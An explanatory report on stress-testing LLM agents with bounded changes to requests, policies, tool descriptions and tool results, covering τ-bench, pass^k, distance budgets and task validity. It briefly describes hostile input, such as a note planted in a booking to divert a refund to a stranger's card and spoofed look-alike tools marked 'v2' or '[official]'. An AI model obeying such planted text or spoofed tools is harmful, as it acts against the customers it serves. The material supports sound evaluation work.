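# Stress testing LLM agents with bounded changes to their inputs and context

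## Agents, tasks and perturbations

Stress testing an LLM agent with bounded changes means taking a task the agent can normally complete, altering something it reads by a limited amount, and checking whether it still completes the task. An LLM (large language model) is a neural network that produces text by continuing the text it receives. An LLM agent is a system in which such a model also calls software that looks up records, books flights or edits files. Most agent benchmarks have one fixed version of each task and report the share of tasks the agent completes. In real use, customers phrase the same request in different ways, software vendors rename fields, and old messages pile up in a conversation. A perturbation is a change of this sort that a tester makes deliberately to see whether it affects the agent's success. The perturbation budget is the stated limit on how much the tester may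 change.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. By reliability they mean repeatable results, tolerance of changed conditions and confidence that tracks actual success.

### What an agent consists of

*Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a bare model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to examining the whole car under various driving conditions. An agent combines the model with a program around it, usually called the scaffold, and a set of tools, which are functions the model may call.

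The scaffold runs a loop. It combines the standing instructions, the user's request and the tool descriptions into one text and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, which gives the name of a function and the values to pass to it. The scaffold executes the call, appends the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. In this basic arrangement, the growing text is the model's only record of what has happened. The loop ends when the conversation ends or the agent reaches a cap on its actions. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, sets the cap at 30.

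A score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models with the same scaffold on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench. Claude Opus 4.1 completed 54.0% of the tasks and DeepSeek R1 completed 10.0%. The scaffold determines what text the model receives and in what order, so a stress test report that names only the model leaves out part of the system tested.

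### The parts of a task

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) defines a task by four components: a natural-language description, an initial state, a set of available tools, and a verifier that compares the initial and final states and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. In this report, a task instance is one specific combination of these components. The task distribution is the population from which instances come, with their probabilities. For an airline, it might be all the requests customers send in a year, with date changes far more common than questions about travelling with a cello. The 50 airline tasks in τ-bench are a small, hand-made collection, and how well any such collection represents a population depends on how its makers chose the tasks.

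One request will serve as the running example:

> Change booking 7QK2 from 12 May to 14 May, keep the aisle seat, spend at most 80 dollars.

Suppose the airline's database holds this booking, an aisle seat on a 12 May flight, and lists three flights on 14 May. The first costs 40 dollars extra but has only middle seats left. The second costs 65 dollars extra and the third 110, and both have free aisle seats. The agent has tools to look up a booking, search for flights and change a booking. It succeeds if the database ends up with 7QK2 in an aisle seat on the second flight and every other record unchanged. This is an end-state check, so the wording of the agent's replies and the order of its tool calls don't affect the result.

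Yao and colleagues score τ-bench in nearly this way. Their airline database holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and the agent has 13 tools, six of which can alter records. A second language model plays the customer. At the end, a program compares the database with the one correct outcome and checks the agent's messages for required facts, such as a price. To ensure that only one outcome was correct, the team ran each draft task with an agent, read the transcript and rewrote the customer's instructions until no ambiguity remained. The check still misses some errors. For example, an agent can pass if it makes the correct change to a booking without first asking for the confirmation that the policy requires.

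The request is a small part of what the agent reads. The table lists everything else it reads in the flight-change task, with one harmless change to each item. A change is harmless if the correct final database stays the same.

| What the agent reads | Content in the flight example | A harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The sentence quoted above | "Please move 7QK2 to 14 May instead of 12 May. I want to keep an aisle seat and pay no more than 80 dollars." |
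| Airline policy | Rules on date changes, refunds and baggage | Put the baggage rules ahead of the rules on date changes |
| Chat history | An earlier question about lounge opening hours | Add an exchange about airport parking |
| Tool descriptions | The flight search takes an origin, a destination and a "date" | Rename "date" to "departure_date", in the description and in the tool itself |
| Tool results | A list of three flights with price and free seats | List the free seats before the price |

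The perturbation targets are the request, the instructions and procedures (here the policy), the carried-over context (here the chat history), and the tools' descriptions and results. A change that seems harmless can alter the task. For example, the wording "Spend about 80 dollars" permits a different booking.

Agents vary widely in how much they depend on this surrounding text. When Yao and colleagues deleted the airline policy from the agent's instructions, success with GPT-4o fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, while success with the weaker GPT-3.5 fell only from 10.8% to 9.6%, apparently because GPT-3.5 had made little use of the policy. Such an agent would also look stable if a tester reworded the policy, so a small drop under perturbation is hard to interpret without knowing how well the agent did before.

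### Clean runs, perturbed runs and repeated runs

A clean run is a run of the agent on the unchanged version of a task instance, and a perturbed run is a run on the changed version of the same instance. If the clean run succeeds and the perturbed run fails, the perturbation may not be the cause. An LLM normally picks each next word partly at random, so the same agent can succeed on one run of a task and fail on another, which is called run-to-run variation. An agent that completes the flight change in three runs out of four will fail a single perturbed run a quarter of the time even if the new wording has no effect.

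Yao and colleagues introduced a measure of this instability, pass^k (read "pass hat k"): the probability that all of k repeated runs succeed, averaged over tasks. To estimate it, a tester runs each task n times, counts the successes c, and computes

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. Say the agent attempts the flight change eight times and succeeds in six. Then pass^1 is 6/8, or 0.75. There are 28 ways to pick two of the eight runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^2 is 15/28, about 0.54. For k = 4 the value is 15/70, about 0.21, and for k = 8 it is zero. The older measure pass@k, which programmers use when any one correct solution will do, counts the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and for k = 2 the same eight runs give 27/28, about 0.96.

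Agents with the same average single-run score can differ in how consistently they solve each task, which matters for stress tests. An agent with a 75% chance on every task has a pass^8 of about 0.10, while one that always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^8 of 0.75. In the original τ-bench experiments, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks in a single run, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If it had had the same 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. So GPT-4o must have solved a good number of tasks nearly every time, and many of its failures came from tasks that it solved in some runs but not others. On those tasks, chance is most easily mistaken for an effect of the perturbation. The models in that experiment are long out of date, but *CAST* (2026), a study of how to train tool-calling agents, still scores τ-bench with the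 same measure.

Each time τ-bench repeats a task, the simulated customer follows the same hidden instructions but words its messages differently. Yao and colleagues set the agent's randomness to the minimum but deliberately gave the customer's model considerable randomness, since real customers vary too. As a result, pass^k on τ-bench already includes the effect of some unmeasured rewording, whereas Rabanser and colleagues define consistency as behaving the same way under identical conditions. To measure the effect of one particular change, a tester has to repeat both the clean and the perturbed versions often enough for the customer's chance wording to average out.

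### From images to agents

The idea of a small, bounded change comes from image recognition. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest changes in pixel values that would make a network mislabel images it had classified correctly. On handwritten digits, changes found this way with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left accuracy at 51%, even though people could hardly read the digits. The team called the images found by the search adversarial examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then wrote the limit as a maximum change per pixel, ε (epsilon). In one demonstration they set it to 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an ordinary 8-bit image. They reasoned that a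 camera would discard any difference below its own precision, so a classifier should not respond to one. A limit that tight leaves the correct label unchanged, so nobody needs to check it.

Text has no equivalent of a tiny change to a pixel's value. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, attacked text classifiers by deleting each word in turn to see which ones most influenced the output, then replacing the influential words with synonyms until the label flipped. Each replacement had to be the same part of speech and keep the sentence's measured similarity to the original above a threshold. The accuracy of BERT, then a leading language model, fell from 90.9% to 13.6% on film reviews, with an average of 6.1% of the words replaced. Other researchers tried paraphrases, deliberate misspellings, and inserted or deleted words, the main families that *Reevaluating Adversarial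 Examples in Natural Language* (2020) distinguishes. Unlike tiny pixel changes, these edits are not guaranteed to preserve meaning. Swapping one word can turn a good review into a lukewarm one, so Jin and colleagues had to ask human judges whether the altered texts still meant the same.

In software engineering, *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way to test programs whose correct output is unknown. For example, it would be laborious to check that a program has found the shortest route between two points in a large network of two-way roads. But swapping the start and destination must give the same distance, and if it doesn't, the program has a bug. A metamorphic relation is a rule of this kind, which states how the output must change or stay the same when the input changes in a known way. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to language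 models, using airline tweets among other test material. Replacing one place name with another should not change whether a model classifies a tweet as positive or negative, but it changed the classification in 6.4% to 20.8% of cases across five models, three of them commercial services.

Metamorphic tests of language can report violations that are not real faults, and this weakness carries over to agents. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) describes about 560,000 such tests on three LLMs, using 36 relations. On average, 18% of the tests found a violation. Terragni's group examined 937 violations by hand and found that only about 62% were real faults. In the others, for instance, a paraphrase had changed the meaning or two differently worded outputs were both acceptable. If that sample is representative, the true failure rate was nearer 11%.

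For agents, Gupta compares final states rather than output text. Two descriptions of the same task must lead to equivalent final states, whatever tool calls the agent makes. A benchmark task already comes with a check for success, so in the flight example the relation lets the tester apply the same database check to any number of rewordings. This avoids false alarms from comparing two pieces of free text, but there is still a risk that a paraphrase changes the task unnoticed.

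### How an early misreading spreads

An image classifier reads its input once and returns a label, whereas an agent's actions partly determine what it reads next. The budget limits what the tester alters, but not how much the rest of the conversation changes as a result. For example, the booking tool might return the date of booking 7QK2 as "12/05" instead of "12 May". In the clean run, the agent finds the booking and searches for flights on 14 May. In the perturbed run, it reads the date as 5 December and tells the customer that the booking contains no flight on 12 May, and the worried customer asks for a refund. After that, the two runs have almost no text in common, although the tester changed only a few characters.

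Yao and colleagues read 36 failed retail conversations with GPT-4o from τ-bench. Some failed because the agent quoted an incorrect price and the customer relied on it when deciding to cancel or exchange. In another, the policy allowed only one exchange per order and required the agent to collect all the items first, but the agent exchanged one item immediately and could not exchange the second afterwards.

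Even without such dramatic turns, small effects grow with the length of the task. If a task takes ten steps, each step succeeds independently and the agent never recovers from a mistake, then raising the error rate per step from 2% to 4% lowers overall success from 82% to 66%. Real agents sometimes recover. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) treats each τ-bench task as a partially observable decision process, in which the agent never sees the database and has to infer its state from messages and tool results. If the agent tries a payment method that does not belong to the customer, τ-bench returns an error message, which can lead the agent to correct itself. It returns no error for a wrong number of paid bags, because that rule exists only in the policy text. The same misreading may therefore add one tool call in one task and ruin the outcome in another, which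 is a good reason to judge both runs by their end states and not by how similar their steps look.

### Ordinary variation, accidental faults and hostile input

Rabanser and colleagues measure only natural variation and incidental faults, leaving out attacks. In the flight example, a customer who writes "the 14th of May" is ordinary variation, and a flight search that times out or returns half of its list is an accidental fault. Hostile input would be a note planted in the booking to make the agent send a refund to a stranger's card. It differs from the other two in how the change comes about, much more than in its size. An attacker keeps trying until something breaks, whereas customers' wording and network outages are not aimed at the agent's weak spots. The handwritten digits showed how much the results can differ between a tiny change found by searching and a huge one made without a search.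 The failure rate under ordinary rewording is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker could do, and an attack's success doesn't show how often customers will run into trouble. The literature does not draw the line consistently. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts users' spelling mistakes under adversarial robustness, though a customer who mistypes a date means no harm, so it is safer to check how a study generated its changes than to rely on its labels.

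## How the size of a perturbation is bounded

For images, Goodfellow and colleagues could state the limit as a single number, because a pixel's brightness is already a quantity. A tester who changes text has to choose how to measure the change before setting a limit on it. The standard condition is

d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Here x is the original text and x′ is the changed version. In an agent test, x might be the customer's request, the airline's policy or a tool description. The function d measures the distance between the two texts, which is zero if they are identical. The budget, ε, is the largest distance the tester allows, and all the texts within that distance of x form its ε-ball.

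The size of a bound ε can only be interpreted relative to its distance measure d. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) gives usual values of 1 to 10 when d counts edits and 0.05 to 0.2 when d compares meanings.

*The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) gives the strict definition of robustness that goes with this condition, which requires the model to give the same answer for every x′ in the ball. The running request, to move booking 7QK2 from 12 May to 14 May, has 18 words, so replacing just one of them with another from a 10,000-word vocabulary already gives about 180,000 variants. An agent benchmark runs a handful of variants per task, so even a perfect score leaves nearly all of the ball untested.

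### Counting edits

The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. The unit can be a character, a word or a token (a word or word fragment, as the model reads it). To compute it in words, let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i words of x and the first j words of x′. Then

D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c },

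where c is 0 if word i of x equals word j of x′, and 1 otherwise. The three options delete a word, insert a word, and keep or replace a word. A program starts from D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j and fills in the table row by row, and the last entry is the edit distance. Dividing it by the length of the longer text gives a normalised distance between 0 and 1.

The next table applies this to four altered versions of the flight request, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

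| Altered request | Word edits | Normalised | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| "… spend at most 80 USD" | 1 | 0.06 | The 65-dollar flight, as before |
| "… spend at most 800 dollars" | 1 | 0.06 | The 65-dollar or the 110-dollar flight |
| "… spend at most 8 dollars" | 1 | 0.06 | No change to the booking |
| "Please move 7QK2 to 14 May instead of 12 May. I want to keep an aisle seat and pay no more than 80 dollars." | 16 | 0.67 | The 65-dollar flight, as before |

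Adding one zero changes the task, so an agent that books the 110-dollar flight has now done what the customer asked, but the original database check counts it as a failure. The complete rewording doesn't change the task, even though it takes ten replacements and six insertions.

No value of ε allows the rewording but excludes the change to 800 dollars. Changing the amount takes a single edit, so only a budget of zero excludes it, and that budget excludes every other change too. Edit distance measures how much of the text has changed, so a tester who wants to preserve the task also needs a condition on meaning. Freezing the numbers, dates and booking reference would help, but it isn't enough, because one edit can still turn "at most 80 dollars" into "at least 80 dollars".

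The effect of a fixed number of edits also depends on the length of the text. Ten word edits could replace more than half of the flight request but would be hard to find in a 2,000-word airline policy. Dividing the number of edits by the text's length corrects for this, but a small normalised distance can still hide a large change in meaning. Deleting "not" from a refund rule in that policy reverses the rule, yet gives a distance of 0.0005.

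### Comparing embeddings

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its makers train it to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Writing E(x) for the vector of x, Maloyan defines semantic distance as

d(x, x′) = 1 − E(x)·E(x′) / (‖E(x)‖ ‖E(x′)‖).

The fraction is the cosine similarity. It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. For the two-number vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/(5×5) = 0.96 and the distance is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. Real embedding models use vectors of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

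Cosine distance should be small between a text and its paraphrase and large when a price limit changes, but it is often too small in the second case. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), inserting "not" into a long sentence saying that additional funding "may be available" leaves the cosine similarity at 0.98. That is a distance of 0.02, which would fall within any usual budget.

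Embedding similarity also captures differences between numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions paired with two answers that differed only in a number. For example, a question might ask who owns over 15% of a company, with one answer giving a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. The correct answer's vector was closer to the question's in 54% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The average was 52.5% for two-digit integers and 50.6% for three-digit integers.

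In *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, Opitz and Michail (2026) found that in most of their 24 models, the similarity between physical quantities depended more on spelling than on size. In both models they examined in detail, "2.5 liters" was closer to "7.5 liters" than to "3 liters". One of the two was all-mpnet-base-v2, which Maloyan uses by default for semantic distance. The models also often failed to place a number written as a word next to the same number in digits. If the original input says "80 dollars", a semantic budget might therefore accept "800 dollars" and reject "eighty dollars", the reverse of what the tester wants.

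The result also depends on the embedding model, so Maloyan advises testers either to fix one model or to check how much the results change with another. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also object that words like "good" and "bad" often lie close together, because embedding models learn from the contexts in which words occur, and these two words occur in similar contexts. They add that a ball in the space of vectors consists almost entirely of points that correspond to no text. *NLP Verification* (2024) makes the related point that even a mathematical proof that a classifier treats a whole region alike is misleading if the embedding model has put a sentence with a different meaning inside that region.

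### How the two distances relate to meaning

*perturber* (Tran, 2026), from IBM Research, presents a service that applies one text change per call, from a catalogue of 68 changes in 11 families that include typing errors, layout and paraphrase. Tran used the language model Llama-3.3-70B to judge whether 313 pairs of original and altered texts had the same meaning, and measured the size of each change by normalised edit distance. The median distance was 0.13 for the character family, which includes altered capitals, accents and look-alike letters, and reached 0.52 for rewrites by a language model.

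Tran then compared both distances with the judge's verdicts using Spearman correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite order to 1 for the same order. The correlation was 0.57 for embedding similarity and −0.37 for edit distance. The judge thus tended to give a verdict of "same meaning" to pairs with similar embeddings, and gave it somewhat less often to pairs with large edits. Squaring the correlations shows that the verdicts share about a third of their variation in ranking with embedding similarity and about a seventh with edit distance, which is far too little for either to replace the judge.

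Tran calls the edit distance nearly independent of the verdict, which slightly understates a correlation of −0.37. The paper sensibly uses the distance to show that the altered texts were not almost identical to the originals, which would have made a high rate of "same meaning" verdicts worthless. The results by family support the weak link between edit size and meaning. The judge accepted every pair in the formatting family, while the character family was among those with low acceptance rates, despite its small median distance.

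All 313 pairs came from only six source texts, so the correlations could differ considerably on other material. The examples Tran prints include "What is the capital of France" and a sentence about a quick brown fox. They contain no price limit or date that a one-character edit could corrupt, so the correlations are weak evidence about requests like the flight change, where small edits can do the most damage.

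### Material without a natural distance

Both distances work even less well for tool schemas, which are machine-readable lists of the fields a tool accepts and their types. Reversing the order of the fields moves nearly all of the text but leaves every valid call valid. Changing one type from "string" to "integer" edits a single word but makes all earlier calls invalid. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) conclude that tool descriptions and schemas have "no natural perturbation radius", and replace the distance with a declared random generator.

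Their generator, a second language model, adds tools to the collection from which an agent chooses. In the main experiments, the collection holds 300 tools. A search step passes the ten that best match the request to the agent's language model, which picks one. The generator writes five new tools, each with a name, a description and a schema. A fixed program then copies the schema of a tool the agent has already chosen, swaps some letters for look-alikes and appends a marker such as "v2" or "[official]". This repeats for ten rounds, and in each round the generator takes into account which tool the agent has just picked. In the flight example, the agent might find a "flight_search_v2" beside the real flight search, with the same fields but no working service.

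The limit here is five added tools per round, plus a procedure that determines which tools can appear and how likely each is. A reader can't judge such a budget from the number alone, so the tester also has to publish the generating model, its instructions, the list of markers and the random settings. Changing any of these changes the budget. Yeon and colleagues can attach statistical guarantees to their results because the probabilities are fixed.

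Because the generator responds to the agent's choices, two agents tested under the same budget see different tools. The comparison is still fair because both face the same procedure, but a tester can't compare their failures tool by tool. The generator also tends to produce tools that compete for the agent's attention. This is closer to a registry where publishers aggressively promote their tools than to ordinary variation, such as an airline occasionally renaming a field. A tester interested in ordinary variation would declare a milder procedure.

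### ReliabilityBench: adding up allowed edits

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska would stop using distance to bound changes to ordinary language as well. They propose rules that each produce one kind of variation, and a judge that rejects any text that no longer fits the task. A model is robust to a rule if its average performance on the variants falls by no more than a stated tolerance. The budget becomes a list of allowed edits, which allows rewordings that single-word swaps would never produce, such as changing "the movie was good" to "an enjoyable thriller".

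ReliabilityBench turns such a list into a scale. Gupta writes a task's four parts (description, initial state, tools and end-state check) as τ = (d, S₀, T, v), where d no longer means a distance. The severity of the changes to the description is

ε = Σᵢ wᵢ · 1[MRᵢ applied].

Each MRᵢ is a metamorphic relation for one kind of edit, such as replacing words with synonyms, reordering constraints or adding an irrelevant detail. The bracket equals 1 if the tester applied that kind of edit and 0 if not, and wᵢ is the weight of that kind of edit. If synonym replacement and reordering each had a weight of 0.1, a request with both would have ε = 0.2. The formula gives the same ε whether the tester replaces one word or ten.

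A second scale, λ, describes faults in the tools. At λ = 0.2, for instance, Gupta's settings make 17.5% of tool calls fail, through timeouts, limits on the number of requests, incomplete results, renamed fields or stale data. Together with the number of repeated runs, k, the two scales define the reliability surface

R(k, ε, λ) = E[ passᵏ of the agent on perturbed tasks, under faults at level λ ],

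where E is the average over the task distribution and passᵏ is the measure from τ-bench. R(2, 0.1, 0), for example, is the chance that both of two runs succeed on lightly reworded tasks with no faults.

Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old models, on 20 tasks, five each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model ran in two scaffolds. ReAct alternates written reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step where the model reviews its failures. Each task ran twice in each scaffold at every combination of three levels of ε (0, 0.1 and 0.2) and two of λ (0 and 0.2), which gives 20 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 480 episodes per model. A further 320 episodes tested types of fault separately, for a total of 1,280.

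Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% at ε = 0 to 88.1% at ε = 0.2. Each level has 160 episodes on a set of only 20 tasks, so this is a drop from 155 successes to 141. Gemini lost 7.5 points in ReAct and 10 points in Reflexion, so the extra reflection did not protect it. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 95.0% to 88.75%.

In the separate fault tests, the agents succeeded in 79 of 80 episodes with timeouts alone, 78 with incomplete results, 77 with a mixture and 75 with request limits. Gupta calls request limits the most harmful fault, but they led to only two fewer successes than the mixture.

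Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Gupta reports the same losses, 7.5 points for ReAct and 10 for Reflexion, as the effect of raising λ from 0 to 0.2. Losses that large are hard to reconcile with 77 successes out of 80 under mixed faults at the same λ, so one set of figures may be mislabeled. Gupta also gives 96.88% as the value of the surface with neither rewording nor faults. That condition has 80 episodes, and no whole number of successes out of 80 gives 96.88%. The figure does match the success rate across the 160 episodes that pool runs with and without faults. The reported fall between ε = 0 and ε = 0.2 probably describes these episodes accurately, but the effects of rewording and faults are hard to separate.

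### Testing the scale

Gupta assigns the weights rather than measuring them, and never lists their values. The contents of the levels also differ between the formal definition and the experiments.

| ε | Edits in the definition | Edits in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Synonyms | Synonyms, date formats, reordered constraints |
| 0.2 | Also reordered constraints and irrelevant details | Also irrelevant details, mid-task corrections and paraphrase |
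| 0.3 | Also paraphrase and corrections | Not tested |

The experimental level 0.2 includes every edit that the definition assigns only to 0.3, and it also includes date formats. If each request received every edit listed for its level, the formula gives level 0.2 a severity of at least 0.3. If each request received only some of them, two requests at the same level may have received quite different changes. Either way, a tester who built level 0.2 from the definition would run a milder test than Gupta did.

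Even if the contents of each level are consistent, a perturbation of 0.2 need not be twice as severe as one of 0.1. Gupta observes that success drops most steeply at 0.1. This could mean that agents are sensitive to slight changes and that their performance then levels off. It could equally mean that the first level contains edits these two models handle badly, or that the step from 0 to 0.1 is larger than the step from 0.1 to 0.2. We can't tell from the scale which explanation is right.

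The same problem affects the slope and volume that Gupta uses to summarize the surface. From ε = 0 to ε = 0.2, Gemini lost about 4.4 points per 0.1 increase in ε. If Gupta had labelled the upper level 0.4, the slope would be half as steep, even though every episode would have ended the same way.

The fault scale is better defined because testers can measure a failure rate by counting failed calls, both in a test and in a company's logs. But Gupta's settings change the kinds of fault along with the rate. At λ = 0.1, the faults are timeouts, slow responses and empty results. At λ = 0.2, timeouts remain, but request limits, incomplete results, renamed fields and stale data replace slow responses and empty results. A drop in performance between these levels could therefore come from more faults or from worse ones.

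### What a severity scale needs

A severity scale needs at least a defensible order. A tester can get one by nesting, so that each level contains all the edits of the level below, or by increasing the amount of one kind of edit, such as typing errors per hundred words. Ranking different kinds of edit by size is not enough, because a smaller edit can do more harm. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, report that rewriting a tool's description reduced success roughly four times as much as adding or removing a whole tool. They explain that a tool with a false description still runs and returns no error, so the agent has no sign that it has misunderstood the tool. Their benchmark has no severity scale. It sorts changes by which part of the input they affect and by whether they remove, add or falsify information, and compares the results by kind.

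Testers must also rank edits by something other than the agents' failures. If a tester labels an edit "heavy" because agents fail on it, scores will fall as severity rises by construction. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) has a better basis for ranking its two levels of renamed tools. The lower level uses synonyms that passed a check for equal meaning, and the upper level uses meaningless labels such as "z1". The meaningless labels give the agent less information regardless of how it scores, which supports calling the upper level more severe, though not by any particular factor.

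The tester has to apply the same edits to every task at a given level, and use the same tasks at every level. Suppose an agent always solves 15 easy tasks and never solves 5 hard ones, so it scores 75% on the unchanged set. If the tester leaves the hard tasks out of the top level because their requests have too many constraints to paraphrase safely, the score there rises to 100%, and the agent would seem to benefit from heavy rewording.

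Heavier edits are also more likely to break the task. If one in ten requests at the highest severity level has lost its price limit or acquired a wrong date, the score at that level can fall by up to ten points without any weakness in the agent. A tester therefore needs to check separately at each level whether the edits preserved the meaning of the requests, because if faulty edits become more common as severity rises, scores fall as they would for a fragile agent.

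To calculate a slope or an area, or to call one perturbation "twice as severe" as another, the tester also needs equal steps between levels. This requires a unit that exists outside the test, such as typing errors per hundred words, irrelevant messages in the chat history, or failed calls per hundred. If an agent's success rate drops five points for each additional typing error per hundred words, an airline can compare that result with the error rate in its own customers' messages. If the levels have only an order, the tester can report the success rate at each level and whether it falls from one to the next, but the slope between them depends on how the tester chose to space the labels.

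## When a perturbed task is still the same task

Suppose an agent completes the flight change when it gets the original request but fails when it gets a reworded one. The failure is evidence of fragility only if the rewording left the task intact, which can mean any of four things:

- Same meaning: a human reader would take both versions to ask for the same thing.
- Same correct end state: the same final database counts as success.
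- Solvable: at least one path to the correct result remains, including by asking the customer.
- Executable: the test software can still run the tools and score the result.

Each change in the table breaks one condition and leaves the other three in place.

| Change to the flight task | Condition it breaks | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| "At most 80 dollars" becomes "at most 100 dollars" | Same meaning | None, because the 65-dollar flight is still the only one that fits |
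| The tester adds a fourth flight, 60 dollars extra with a free aisle seat | Same correct end state | The check fails an agent that books the new flight, although it fits the request |
| The search tool stops listing the 65-dollar flight | Solvable | Every agent fails |
| The tester renames the "seat" field in the database but not in the success check | Executable | Every agent fails, even one that books the right seat |

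The new price limit leaves the correct booking unchanged only because of the flights in this database. If the third flight cost 95 dollars instead of 110, the same edit would make a second booking correct. A tester whose edits preserve the task's meaning doesn't have to check every task for such coincidences.

Faults in the test software also occur in practice. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports two airline tasks in τ-bench where a data type mismatch made the grader reject correct actions.

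### Comparing end states

Gupta defines end-state equivalence with a pair of functions, φ and ψ. The function φ changes the task description, and ψ states how the correct final state should change in response. For most rewordings ψ changes nothing, and the requirement is

v(S_f, S₀) = v(S′_f, S₀),

where v is the success check, S₀ the starting state, and S_f and S′_f the final states of the clean and perturbed runs. If the tester moved the requested date to 15 May, ψ would move the expected booking too. A change of meaning can therefore still give a fair test, provided that the tester changes the check to match.

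The equation compares two verdicts, so it also holds when both runs fail. An agent that wrongly books the 110-dollar flight every time satisfies it, which is why a tester also needs the success rates.

It also matters how much of the final state the check examines. In one of Gupta's travel tasks, the agent must book the cheapest flight for Bob, and the check confirms that this flight is booked in his name. As described, it would also pass an agent that booked him a second, more expensive flight. τ-bench compares the whole database and would catch the extra booking, but such a strict comparison can reject harmless differences. In *SABER*, an Amazon study of where agents go wrong, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a τ-bench task whose answer key accepted a new booking with no checked bags but rejected one with three free bags, though the policy allowed both. They rewrote the key to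 accept both. A key that rejects an acceptable outcome is a particular problem for perturbation tests, because rewording the task may lead the agent from one acceptable outcome to another.

### When the request leaves something out

Missing information is the hardest case. If the tester deletes the new date, the request reads "Change booking 7QK2 from 12 May, keep the aisle seat, spend at most 80 dollars." No agent can reliably complete this without more information. But if a simulated customer knows the date, the agent can ask for it and reach the same correct final database as before, even though the request has lost part of its meaning.

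The score then depends on how the test treats a question from the agent. Suppose two agents make no other mistakes, but one asks for the date and the other books the nearest date with a suitable flight, which is the right date in 30% of tasks.

| How the test treats a question | Agent that asks | Agent that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the run as a failure | 0% | 30% |
| Allows it, and the customer answers | 100% | 30% |
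| Requires it before any booking | 100% | 0% |

A test that gives the agent no chance to ask questions measures how willing it is to guess and how lucky it is, so it ranks the two agents in the wrong order. Small test databases also make guessing easier, because an agent that finds flights on only one date will pick that date.

If testers allow the agent to ask a question, they can leave the end-state check unchanged, but the customer must be able to answer. If they require a question, they also need to inspect the conversation, because the final database looks the same whether the agent asked or guessed correctly. Requiring a question is worth the extra check when a wrong guess would cost the customer money. The requirement should apply only if the agent could not have found the date elsewhere, such as in the chat history. In either case, the result shows how well the agent notices missing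 information. This is a different skill from handling new wording, so testers should report it separately.

Gupta's results may include some failures of this kind. Gupta reports that agents failed travel tasks because they didn't supply payment information when confirming a booking. The travel task printed in the paper has no payment details in its request or starting state, and Gupta describes no simulated customer for the agent to ask. If the other travel tasks were similar, the agents could have succeeded only by making up the details.

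An agent can recover a missing detail by asking the customer only if the customer has it. Cuadron and colleagues judged the simulated customer's hidden instructions in τ-bench too vague in 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 retail tasks. For example, the instructions might say to pay with "the credit card" when the account has two cards and the benchmark accepts only one. If the agent asks which card to use, the model simulating the customer has to make up an answer. Deleting a detail from the customer's opening message can therefore leave a task solvable, but deleting it from the hidden instructions usually doesn't.

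Gaps like this are common in other benchmarks too. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) analyzes the corrections that experts made to 17 questions in BIXBench, a benchmark of biological data analysis. Of the 24 faults, 21 were in the instructions, and most of those were ambiguous terms or missing constraints.

### How testers check validity

The easiest way to keep a perturbed task the same is to restrict the edits. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in standard test sets with typing errors, padding, added context and paraphrases, but blocked typing errors inside equations. A single perturbation changed the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. *Brittlebench* tests question answering, but tests of agents have the same validity problem.

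Rules for perturbing a task prevent only the changes in meaning that their writers anticipated. Romanou and colleagues found that splitting a phrase such as "greater than" could alter a question's logic, and that deleting "of" or "to" could make a relation between quantities ambiguous. Deleting small words from the flight request might leave "Change booking 7QK2 12 May 14 May, keep aisle seat, spend 80 dollars", which doesn't show which date is the new one and makes 80 dollars the amount to spend instead of the limit.

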